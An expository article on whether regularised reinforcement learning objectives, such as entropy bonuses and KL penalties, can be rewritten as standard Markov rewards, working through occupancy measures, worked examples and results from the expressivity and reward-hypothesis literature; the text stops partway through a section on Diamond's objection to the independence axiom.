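# Whether regularised reinforcement learning objectives can be written as standard reward functions

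## Rewards, regularisers and three meanings of "express"

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total reward. The reward is a number attached to each step, and in the standard setting it depends only on the situation the agent was in, what it did, and where it ended up. Many widely used methods add a regulariser, a term that depends on the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. The regulariser may be a bonus for keeping those choices random or a penalty for drifting away from some earlier policy. Whether a designer can fold it into an ordinary reward and get the same objective back depends a good deal on what "the same objective" means.

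### The standard objective

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it in a form that most of this literature shares. In this form, an MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s,a,s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

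A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend on the current state alone, as they do in everything that follows unless the text says otherwise. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Since both the policy and the environment may be random, the agent maximises the expected return:

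J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A standard reward, also called a Markov reward, is a function R that assigns each transition (s,a,s′) a number fixed in advance. Some papers let the reward depend only on s and a. Within one environment, either form works, because replacing R(s,a,s′) with its average over next states doesn't change any policy's expected return. But that average depends on the transition probabilities, so, as Skalse and Abate point out, the two rewards are equivalent only relative to one particular set of transition probabilities.

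There is a second way to write J(π), and most of the arguments about regularisers rest on it. For each transition, take the probability that the policy makes it at step t, weight that by γᵗ, and add up over all steps. The result is the transition's occupancy:

η(s,a,s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

If γ is 0.9 and the policy is certain to make a transition at steps 0 and 2 and at no other step, the occupancy of that transition is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The policy's occupancy measure is the list of these numbers for all transitions.

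Now write out the expected return. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all transitions, of the probability of the transition times its reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add up over t, and collect the terms that belong to the same transition. Its reward is the same number at every step, so it comes outside the sum over time, and what is left multiplying it is exactly the occupancy:

J(π) = Σ η(s,a,s′) R(s,a,s′), summed over all transitions

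A policy's expected return is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the occupancies. If one policy's occupancies lie exactly halfway between those of two others, its expected return lies exactly halfway between theirs, whatever the reward. The return is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because those probabilities multiply over several steps. So evaluating a policy has two stages. The first is to compute its occupancies, which does not involve the reward, and the second is to compute the expected return as a linear function of those occupancies.

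A policy can also be recovered almost entirely from its occupancies. Dividing the occupancy of action a in state s by the total occupancy of s gives π(a|s). For this reason, *AutoQD* (2025), a paper on discovering diverse behaviours, treats occupancies as a complete description of what a policy does. The recovery fails only at states the policy never visits, where the division is zero by zero. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) rules that case out by giving every state some chance of being the starting state.

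### What a regulariser adds

The commonest regulariser uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π(·|s)) = − Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Here π(·|s) is the set of action probabilities in state s. The entropy H is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln K, when it spreads probability evenly over K actions. An entropy bonus adds τH to the reward at every step, where the weight τ is called the temperature. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes the same term as a penalty on near-deterministic policies.

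A KL penalty compares the policy with a reference policy π₀ instead, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln[ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

This is 0 when the policy and the reference are the same, and it grows as they differ more. It is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under the reference, as defined in *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026).

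Both fit one general form, the one that Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use when they compare 17 ways of specifying an objective:

Jτ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − τ F(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

F can be any function that turns a distribution over actions into a number. Setting F to minus the entropy gives the entropy bonus. Most other papers also require F to be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches.

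The KL penalty does not fit this formula directly, because the reference policy usually differs from state to state while F does not. Splitting the logarithm shows that minus τ times the KL divergence equals τH plus the policy's average of τ ln π₀(a|s). The values of τ ln π₀(a|s) are fixed in advance for each state and action, so the second term is already a standard reward, provided π₀ gives every action some probability. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a standard reward that is higher for actions the reference policy favours, and only the entropy bonus is in dispute.

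Derman and colleagues observe that a regularised MDP looks like an MDP with a modified reward, but that the modification applies to the expected reward in a state and not to the reward function itself. The expected reward under R is an average over actions, so it is linear in the action probabilities. Adding the regulariser F makes the quantity nonlinear in both the action probabilities and the occupancies. It is still a function of the occupancies, because the action probabilities are ratios of occupancies. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes this explicit by writing the entropy-regularised problem as a linear program over occupancies with a conditional-entropy term added.

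The best policy under an entropy bonus has a simple formula. In an ordinary MDP, let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next:

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

With the bonus, the maximum gives way to a smoothed maximum, and the result is the soft Bellman equation:

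Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ τ ln Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) ]

The equation has exactly one solution, and the unique best policy follows the softmax rule, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) gives the rule for a KL penalty, which multiplies each exponential by π₀(a|s). "Temperature" means τ in some papers and 1/τ in others.

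The smoothed maximum differs from the real one by at most τ ln K for K actions, according to *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019). Their planning algorithm uses the smoothness to estimate the value of a state to accuracy ε with on the order of 1/ε⁴ calls to a simulator, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee does not depend on the problem. They knew of no algorithm for the unregularised case with a polynomial guarantee in the worst case.

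There are several other reasons to regularise. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never learn about the others, and an entropy bonus keeps it exploring. A KL penalty keeps each update near an already trusted policy. Grill and colleagues cite TRPO, a widely used training algorithm, as a case where the divergence between the old and new policies limits the size of each step. Skalse and Abate mention that regularisation can also be used outside training, to model people. Someone who might miss a connection may sensibly prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with changes, and the entropy term roughly captures that preference for plans that tolerate mistakes.

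A designer may also add an entropy bonus to make the final policy robust. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, trained agents to reach a target past the edge of a cliff. As they raised the temperature, the most likely path moved away from the edge, which made it longer but more robust to noise in the agent's actions. They distinguish this from the usual reason for adding entropy, which is that it helps the agent explore during learning, whereas robustness is a property of the final policy. A bonus added for exploration looks like a training aid, but it is much harder to say that a bonus added for robustness is not part of what the designer wanted.

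### One decision, two actions

In a small example that illustrates most of the issues, the agent chooses between two actions and the episode ends. The first action has reward 1, the second 0, and there is an entropy bonus with τ = 1. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of taking the first action, and its value is p + H(p).

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
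| Always the first action (p = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the second action (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| Softmax optimum (p = 0.731) | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |

The softmax rule gives the action with reward 1 an optimal probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731. The optimal value is the smoothed maximum of the two rewards, ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. This exceeds the true maximum of 1 by 0.313, within the upper bound of ln 2 = 0.693.

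The ranking is odd if one considers only the rewards. A coin flip beats always taking the better action, which has a value of 1. A policy that takes the worse action about 65 per cent of the time also has a value of 1. This ranking depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.1, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.99995, and the coin flip has a value of only 0.569, well below that of always taking the better action.

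If the reference policy chooses both actions with equal probability, replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty lowers every value by 0.693 without changing the ranking. Now suppose the reference policy takes the second, worse action nine times in ten. With the same weight of 1, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.232, only a modest increase from the reference policy's 0.1.

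### Same values, same ordering, same best policies

Suppose someone proposes a standard reward R′ to replace a regularised objective. "R′ expresses the objective" could mean at least three things, each of which implies the next.

- **Same values.** Every policy has the same expected return under R′ as it has value under the regularised objective. In the example, the four policies in the table must come out at 1, 0, 1.193 and 1.313, and every other p must match as well.
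- **Same policy ordering.** R′ ranks all policies in the same order, ties included, whatever numbers it gives them. The softmax policy must beat the coin, the coin must beat the sure first action, and so on down.
- **Same best policies.** The policies that maximise expected return under R′ are exactly those that maximise the regularised objective. Here p = 0.731 must come out on top, and alone.

These meanings differ even for ordinary rewards. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the ordering. In a single choice among three actions, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and rewards of 3, 1, 2 give the same best policy but rank the second and third actions differently. The third meaning needs the word "alone" because, without it, R′ could be zero everywhere, which makes every policy a best policy.

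Much of the literature works with orderings of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, and Subramani and colleagues both choose orderings because training on a hard problem often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

The answer also depends on which policies are being ranked. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Regularisers pose no problem for these policies. If a policy is certain to take action a, then F is a fixed number for that action, and subtracting τ times that number from R gives a standard reward with exactly the right values. For an entropy bonus the number is zero, so R needs no change. The difficulty arises only with policies that randomise, which are the ones an entropy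 bonus is meant to favour.

Meanings of "express" also differ in whether the same reward must work in every environment. In the definition that Subramani and colleagues use, one way of specifying objectives can express another only if it reproduces every ordering the other can produce, in every environment. The designer may still choose a different reward and discount factor for each environment. A stricter requirement is that one reward work in all the environments at once. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that captures the task, but no single reward captures it in all of them. The stricter requirement is a natural one for regularisers, because a designer can write down R, F and τ without knowing the transition probabilities and might reasonably want a replacement that also carries over between environments.

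Given an environment, a reward R, a discount factor, a regulariser F and a weight τ > 0, is there a standard reward R′ that matches the regularised objective? Matching could mean that R′ gives all stationary policies, including randomised ones, the same values, that it puts them in the same order, or that it has the same best policies. If such a reward exists in one environment, does one exist in every environment?

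Subramani and colleagues prove that standard rewards cannot, in general, reproduce the ordering of policies given by a regularised objective. They also ask whether the objectives that rewards miss are reasonable. Anyone who thinks they are not can accept the proof and keep the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Another response is to redefine the action. In a proof in *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023), the agent chooses a whole probability distribution at each step, and the KL term is an additional cost. Derman and colleagues keep the original actions and show that a regularised objective is equivalent to the worst case over a set of standard rewards, as if an opponent chose the reward after seeing the policy. Someone who cares only about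 the policy at the end of training may settle for a reward that gives the same best policy, even if it ranks the others differently. The reward can also depend on the history of the run, for instance through a reward machine, a finite-state device that selects which reward function applies at each step. If the regulariser is only an aid to training, no reward has to express it, because it was never part of the goal.

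## The case that a standard reward cannot express a regulariser

Take again the agent that chooses once between two actions, with reward 1 for the first, reward 0 for the second and an entropy bonus of weight 1. Suppose a designer drops the bonus and tries to make up for it with new rewards, r₁ for the first action and r₂ for the second. A policy that takes the first action with probability p then has an expected return of

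p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂

Plotted against p, this is a straight line from r₂ to r₁, so every mixture of the actions has a value between those of the two pure policies. The regularised value p + H(p) peaks at p = 0.731, well above its value at either pure policy, so no choice of r₁ and r₂ can reproduce it.

The replacement reward therefore fails in all three senses of "express". Matching the values of the pure policies requires r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, which gives the coin flip a value of 0.5 instead of 1.193. The replacement can't match the ordering, because it never ranks the coin flip above both pure policies. It can't match the best policies either, because expected reward is linear in the probability of choosing the first action, so the best policy is a pure one or, if r₁ = r₂, all policies are equally good.

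Lowering the temperature τ doesn't make the sure first action optimal while τ stays positive. The entropy curve becomes infinitely steep as p approaches 1, so a small enough step away from certainty gains more in bonus than it loses in reward. The gain may be tiny, though. At τ = 0.1, the best mixture beats the sure first action by about 0.0000045, so the loss can be negligible even when an exact match is impossible.

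### From one decision to any MDP

In a longer problem, changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent returns to that state, so the expected return need not be a straight line in p. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. If it leaves with probability p at each step, its expected return is p / (1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves half the time gets 0.909 rather than the 0.5 a straight line would give, because whenever it stays it gets another chance to leave.

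But 0.909 is still between 0 and 1, and this holds in general. Let A and B be two policies that differ only in state x, and write η(s,a) for the occupancy of taking action a in state s. Occupancies obey a balance condition. The total occupancy of any state s′ equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the occupancy that flows in:

Σₐ η(s′,a) = P(s₀ = s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) η(s,a), summed over all s and a

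Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy this condition in every state are the occupancies of some policy. The condition is linear, so if the occupancies of A and B satisfy it, any weighted average with weight 1 − w on A and w on B does too.

To find the policy behind such an average, divide each action's occupancy by the total for its state. Outside x, A and B have the same action probabilities, so the new policy has them as well. In x, the new policy mixes A's action probabilities with B's, and as w goes from 0 to 1 the mixture passes through every proportion from all A to all B. Every policy that mixes A and B at x therefore has occupancies on the straight segment between theirs. (If the agent can never reach x, all these policies have the same occupancies.)

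The position on the segment is generally different from the mixing probability. If the total occupancy of x is d_A under A and d_B under B, a policy that follows B at x with probability m has

w = m d_A / (m d_A + (1 − m) d_B)

In the stay-or-leave example, the agent that always stays has an occupancy of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in its state, and the agent that leaves at once has an occupancy of 1. An equal mixture of the two agents gives w = 5/5.5 = 0.909, the same figure as before.

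The expected return under a standard reward is linear in the occupancies, so as the mixture shifts from A to B, the return moves steadily from A's value to B's and stays between them. Dadashi and colleagues prove a version of this for value functions, which list the expected return from each starting state. Their "line theorem" shows that, for any number of actions, the value functions of policies that agree in all states but one form a line segment, along which no state's value rises while another's falls.

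The restriction to one state is essential. Suppose an agent has to turn left at one junction and right at the next to collect a reward of 1, and any other turn ends the run with nothing. Always turning left or always turning right gets 0, but flipping a coin at each junction collects the reward a quarter of the time. A standard reward can therefore rank a mixture above both of the policies being mixed if they differ in two states. This argument shows that an objective is beyond standard rewards only if the objective ranks a mixture this way when the policies differ in a single state.

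If an MDP has a reachable state with at least two actions, no standard reward ranks all policies the same way as an objective with an entropy bonus. Let x be such a state and a one of its actions. The best policy under the bonus gives every action some probability. Let A be the same policy except that it always takes a in x. Let B be the same policy except that it never takes a in x and rescales the probabilities of the other actions to sum to one. The best policy is a mixture of A and B at x. It is also unique, apart from its behaviour in states the agent never reaches, so its regularised value is strictly higher than both of theirs. Under a standard reward, its value would have to lie between theirs. Changing the discount factor along with the reward doesn't help, because the argument holds for every γ.

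The possible occupancies form a polytope, and a standard reward is a linear function on it. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove that the entropy term is concave in the occupancies, so it curves over the polytope like a dome. The concavity is not obvious, because each action probability is a ratio of occupancies and its denominator changes too. Neu and colleagues work with the long-run average reward and note that the theory carries over to discounted problems.

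The concavity of entropy lets us compare policies that differ in many states, provided we average their occupancies instead of their action probabilities. Suppose two policies tie under the entropy-regularised objective but have different action probabilities in some state that both visit. The policy whose occupancies are the average of theirs then scores higher than both under that objective. Under a standard reward, this averaged policy could at most match the better of the two.

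Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for the sense of "express" that requires only the same best policies. A set of policies is the set of best policies for some standard reward if and only if there is a non-empty list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies best. Conversely, all best policies for a standard reward share the same optimal Q, so the permitted actions are those with the highest Q in each state. Their example is rock, paper, scissors, where no standard reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only best policy.

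Under a standard reward, a random policy can therefore be optimal, but never the only optimal policy. The softmax policy gives every action some probability, so if it is optimal under some standard reward, every action must be optimal in every state the agent can reach, and every other policy is equally good.

### Comparing whole ways of specifying objectives

Subramani and colleagues pose the question more generally in a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They separate an MDP into an environment, which is the MDP without its reward and discount factor, and an objective, which is anything that ranks the environment's stationary policies, with ties allowed. For standard rewards, the objective is a pair (R, γ). For regularised reinforcement learning, it also includes the function F and its weight.

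They call each way of specifying objectives a formalism. If Ord_X(E) is the set of all rankings that formalism X can produce in environment E, then X can express Y if

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E

The comparison covers all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, including each formalism paired with itself, and settles whether one can express the other. A positive answer requires a construction that works in every environment, while a single inexpressible ranking in one environment is enough for a negative answer. The statement that standard rewards cannot express regularised objectives would therefore be true even if failures were very rare. The argument from the best policy shows that they are not rare for entropy bonuses.

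Proposition B.5 in their paper shows that regularised reinforcement learning can express standard rewards. The proof sets the weight of the regulariser to zero, so the result depends on allowing a weight of zero, or an F that does nothing. If the regulariser is an entropy bonus with a positive weight, no ranking can come from both a regularised objective and a standard reward in any environment where the agent has a choice to make. This is because every entropy-regularised ranking puts some one-state mixture above both of the policies it mixes, and no ranking from a standard reward does.

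Proposition B.35 gives a ranking of policies that standard rewards cannot express. The agent chooses once between two actions, one leading only to run A and the other only to run B, and both runs have the same return. Subramani and colleagues compare three policies: one that always produces A, one that always produces B, and one that produces A with probability p and B otherwise. The regulariser F is the Shannon entropy.

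The printed formula subtracts F with a positive weight, so the objective penalises entropy. If both runs have return 0 and the weight is 1, each pure policy has value 0 and a coin flip between them has value −0.693. Reversing the sign of the weight, which the definition allows, turns the penalty into the usual entropy bonus. The coin flip then has value 0.693, above both pure policies.

Against this they set a very generous alternative, a function f that assigns any number it likes to each complete run. Policies are then ranked by their expected score:

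p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B)

If f(A) and f(B) differ, the mixture ranks between A and B. If they are equal, all three policies tie. The mixture is never strictly worst or strictly best, so no such f reproduces either version of the regularised ranking.

This result is stronger than the case against standard rewards requires, since the discounted sum of standard rewards is only one way to score a run. It also covers rewards that depend on the history, including those a reward machine produces. Ranking history-dependent policies as well as stationary ones does not help either. Subramani and colleagues point out that a formalism that cannot reproduce a ranking of the stationary policies also cannot reproduce that ranking when it is extended to a larger set of policies.

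### Which regularisers do fit

A regulariser causes no trouble if it is linear in the action probabilities:

F(π(·|s)) = Σₐ c(a) π(a|s)

Here c(a) is a fixed number for each action, such as the energy it uses. The regulariser is the average of c, so subtracting τ c(a) from the reward gives a standard reward with exactly the right values in every environment.

If F is not linear, there is some R for which a standard reward cannot replace it. Some mixture of two distributions over actions has a value of F that differs from the corresponding weighted average of F at those two distributions. In a one-step problem, we can choose R so that the two distributions have equal value under the regularised objective. The mixture then has a strictly higher or strictly lower value than both.

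Whether a standard reward can reproduce the ranking of policies under a nonlinear regulariser can depend on R. Let F be p², where p is the probability of the first of two actions, and let its weight be 1. If both rewards are 0, the value is −p², which ranks policies by how seldom they take the first action. A standard reward of −1 for that action and 0 for the other gives the same ranking. If R is instead 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the value is p − p², which is 0 for both pure policies and 0.25 for a coin flip. No standard reward can rank the coin flip above both pure policies, because expected reward is linear in p.

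The KL penalty is partly linear, since with weight β it amounts to the standard reward β ln π₀(a|s) plus an entropy bonus. We can check whether the reward part accounts for most of the penalty's effect using the earlier example, in which the reference policy takes the worse of two actions nine times in ten. With the worse action listed first, the reference probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the rewards are (0, 1). We set β = 1.

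The softmax rule for a KL penalty gives the two actions weights of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e¹ = 0.272, so the best policy under the full objective takes them with probabilities 0.768 and 0.232.

With only the linear part, the favourite action has a reward of 0 + ln 0.9 = −0.105, and the better action has 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.303. The best policy therefore always takes the favourite.

| Policy (favourite, better action) | Full objective | Linear part alone |
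|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite (1, 0) | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Reference policy (0.9, 0.1) | 0.100 | −0.225 |
| Best under the full objective (0.768, 0.232) | 0.159 | −0.383 |
| Always the better action (0, 1) | −1.303 | −1.303 |

The columns differ by the entropy, which is zero for the pure policies. The two mixed policies score higher than always taking the favourite only because of their entropy.

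The replacement badly distorts the original trade-off. The agent always takes the better action with no penalty, takes it 23 per cent of the time with the full penalty, and never takes it with the linear part alone. If the better action's reward rose, the agent with the linear part alone would still never take it until the gap between the two rewards passed ln 9, about 2.197, and would then always take it. Under the full penalty, the probability of taking it rises smoothly and reaches one half at that same gap.

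### Other objectives that run into the same limit

Standard rewards also cannot express some objectives other than regularisers. Skalse and Abate study three other classes of objectives, and their result for those that combine several rewards is the most similar to the mixture argument.

Suppose a designer has k reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their k expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any standard reward reproduces the ranking, then some weighted sum of the k rewards does too. The k returns and the standard reward's return are all linear in the occupancies, so if the k returns together determine the standard reward's return, it must be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate describe this as a version of Harsanyi's theorem on social choice, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

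Suppose a rule ranks policies by their worst return across two rewards. In a single state, one action gives 1 unit of the first reward and none of the second, and the other action does the reverse. Each pure policy has a worst return of 0, while choosing each action with probability 0.5 gives an expected return of 0.5 on both rewards. The mixed policy therefore ranks above both pure policies, as it does under an entropy bonus.

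A standard reward also fails to express risk aversion, but for a somewhat different reason. A risk-averse person may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. One way to express this would be a second reward whose return is a concave function of the first reward's return, so that large totals count for less. Skalse and Abate rule this out by proving that if two standard rewards rank all conceivable runs the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Their proof relies on the return of a single run being linear in the discounted counts of its transitions.

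A concave function of the return is still a score for a complete run, so in a single decision its expected value under a randomised policy lies between its values under the pure policies. The difficulty is in writing that score as a sum of rewards for separate steps. This difficulty disappears in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, because a reward function can then reproduce any transformation of the return. Building that reward function takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and Skalse and Abate object that it would not carry over to another.

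Their third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", and does not depend on linearity. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward for the task. No single reward works in all environments, because the states that allow a return change with the transition probabilities. By contrast, no standard reward can replace an entropy bonus, even when the designer knows the environment completely.

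### What the proof assumes

The mixture argument assumes a finite MDP, but this is probably its least important assumption. The argument's central step is that an average of occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proves this convexity for continuous MDPs too.

 That 2025 paper also proves that the set is closed under a suitable kind of limit.

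The assumption that the agent can see which state it is in matters more. If the two junctions in the earlier example look identical, the agent has to use the same probability p of turning left at both. Its expected return is then γp(1 − p), which is 0 for both deterministic policies and highest at p = 1/2. An ordinary reward therefore makes a random policy strictly best, because changing the policy for one observation changes it in two states at once. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) accordingly restates the line theorem for fully observed MDPs and uses different methods for partial observation.

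The reward must also be a number fixed in advance. If it could depend on the policy, the designer could give the agent a reward of −τ ln π(a|s) for taking action a in state s. The average of this reward over the agent's choices is exactly τH, where H is the policy's entropy in that state, so every policy would get the right value. But the reward for the same action in the same state would then change with the policy, which a standard reward does not allow.

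Finally, the replacement has to keep the original set of actions. Skalse and Abate's definition of equivalence for combined rewards holds the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor fixed, and lets only the reward change. In the two-action example, the agent picks one of the two actions, and p is the probability that it picks a particular one. If choosing p were itself the action, p + H(p) would be an ordinary reward for that action.

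## The case that the limit does not count against rewards

With an entropy bonus, an objective can rank a coin flip between two options above either option, which no standard reward can do. Someone can accept the proof of this and still hold that goals can be written as standard rewards. They might argue that such a ranking isn't a reasonable goal, or that the regulariser was never part of the goal because the designer added it only to help the agent find a policy that earns a lot of reward.

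### Goals as rewards

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a "received scalar signal" (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). An agent receives such a signal from outside or works it out from what it observes. An entropy bonus depends instead on the agent's own action probabilities, so two agents that see and do the same things on a given run can earn different bonuses.

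Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and propose that intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts and remember where it buried them, so one simple reward can require many abilities. Sutton co-wrote the paper, but they distinguish this proposal from his earlier hypothesis about which goals rewards can represent. The new hypothesis is about the abilities that come from pursuing any one such goal.

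The paper also separates problem from solution, which supports the defence of rewards. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, and everything else, including its body and the source of its rewards, belongs to the environment. A footnote compares the distinction between problem and solution to mountain climbing, where the problem is to get up a peak and the ropes and pitons are methods. On that view, an entropy bonus is part of the method. Silver and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe a probabilistic reformulation of reinforcement learning, citing work on maximum entropy, as approximating the goal of reward maximisation. They also allow an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal, provided it serves that goal.

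Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single number can't adequately represent conflicting objectives. A weighted sum misses some of the best trade-offs whatever the weights. No single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain in the first objective outweighs every gain in the second. They also think building a general AI around a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, would drop the reward function and have the agent maximise its probability of completing a goal without breaking any constraints.

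None of this does much to justify the entropy bonus, because people can reject scalar rewards and still see no value in randomising for its own sake. If one action completes the goal with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a coin flip between them completes it with probability 0.5, the average of the two. Under a lexicographic ordering, a coin flip between two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

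### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues work out what preferences must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. They define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. A policy and an environment together produce one such distribution for each length of history. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good at every length from some length onwards.

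Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. Let A, B and C be distributions over histories, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: of any two distributions, at least one is as good as the other. Ties are allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
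- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Independence is the axiom that matters for regularisers. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives you the apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another coin with the same odds gives you the banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You should prefer the first coin, because both coins give you chocolate on tails.

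Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the distributions. If we set the utility of the empty history to zero and define the reward at each step as the increase in utility that the step brings, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, which a standard reward function doesn't allow.

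The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the distribution in which t comes before every history in A. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, but in terms of utility it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step before two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides between a feast and a snack, with a dull wait before one of them, the axiom requires you to be indifferent to which one follows the wait.

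To get a reward from this, let B be the empty history and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is a Markov reward plus a discounted future. Bowling and colleagues prove the converse too, so a Markov reward represents a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

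The discount in this theorem can differ from step to step and take any value from 0 to 1 inclusive. A factor of 1 throughout covers undiscounted totals and long-run averages, while a factor of 0 at the end of an episode cuts off whatever follows. The standard objective, with a single γ below 1, is the special case in which the factor is constant. The theorem does not cover hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate of discounting falls with delay. It also does not accommodate an entropy bonus, which violates independence whatever the discount.

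### How an entropy bonus violates independence

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions that both have reward 0, with an entropy bonus of weight 1. Let A be getting the first outcome for certain, and B getting the second for certain.

1. Both sure options have value 0, so B is at least as good as A.
2. Apply independence with p = 1/2 and with B itself as the third distribution. It follows that ½B + ½B must be at least as good as ½A + ½B.
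3. But ½B + ½B is simply B, so B must be at least as good as a coin flip between A and B.
4. The entropy bonus gives the coin flip a value of ln 2 = 0.693, while B has value 0. The coin flip is strictly better, which contradicts step 3.

The other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold in this example. The objective gives every gamble a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. That number changes smoothly with the probabilities, so for any three gambles ranked from best to worst, some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

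Bowling and colleagues find a similar violation of independence in constrained problems, where the designer maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Mixing in a third history can bring a forbidden option back within the limit and so reverse a preference. They conclude that constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of goals and purposes, and they don't treat the violation as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. A defender of rewards can give the same answer about entropy bonuses, but that answer is convincing only if a reasonable goal has to satisfy independence.

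### The parent and the coin

The economist Peter Diamond challenged independence in 1967, in a comment on Harsanyi's work on social choice. Suppose two people have an equal claim to something that only one of them can have. Giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, yet tossing a coin seems better than either, because then both have a chance. Diamond was willing to accept the principle for an individual's own choices but objected to it for society's, where people also care about how the decision is made.

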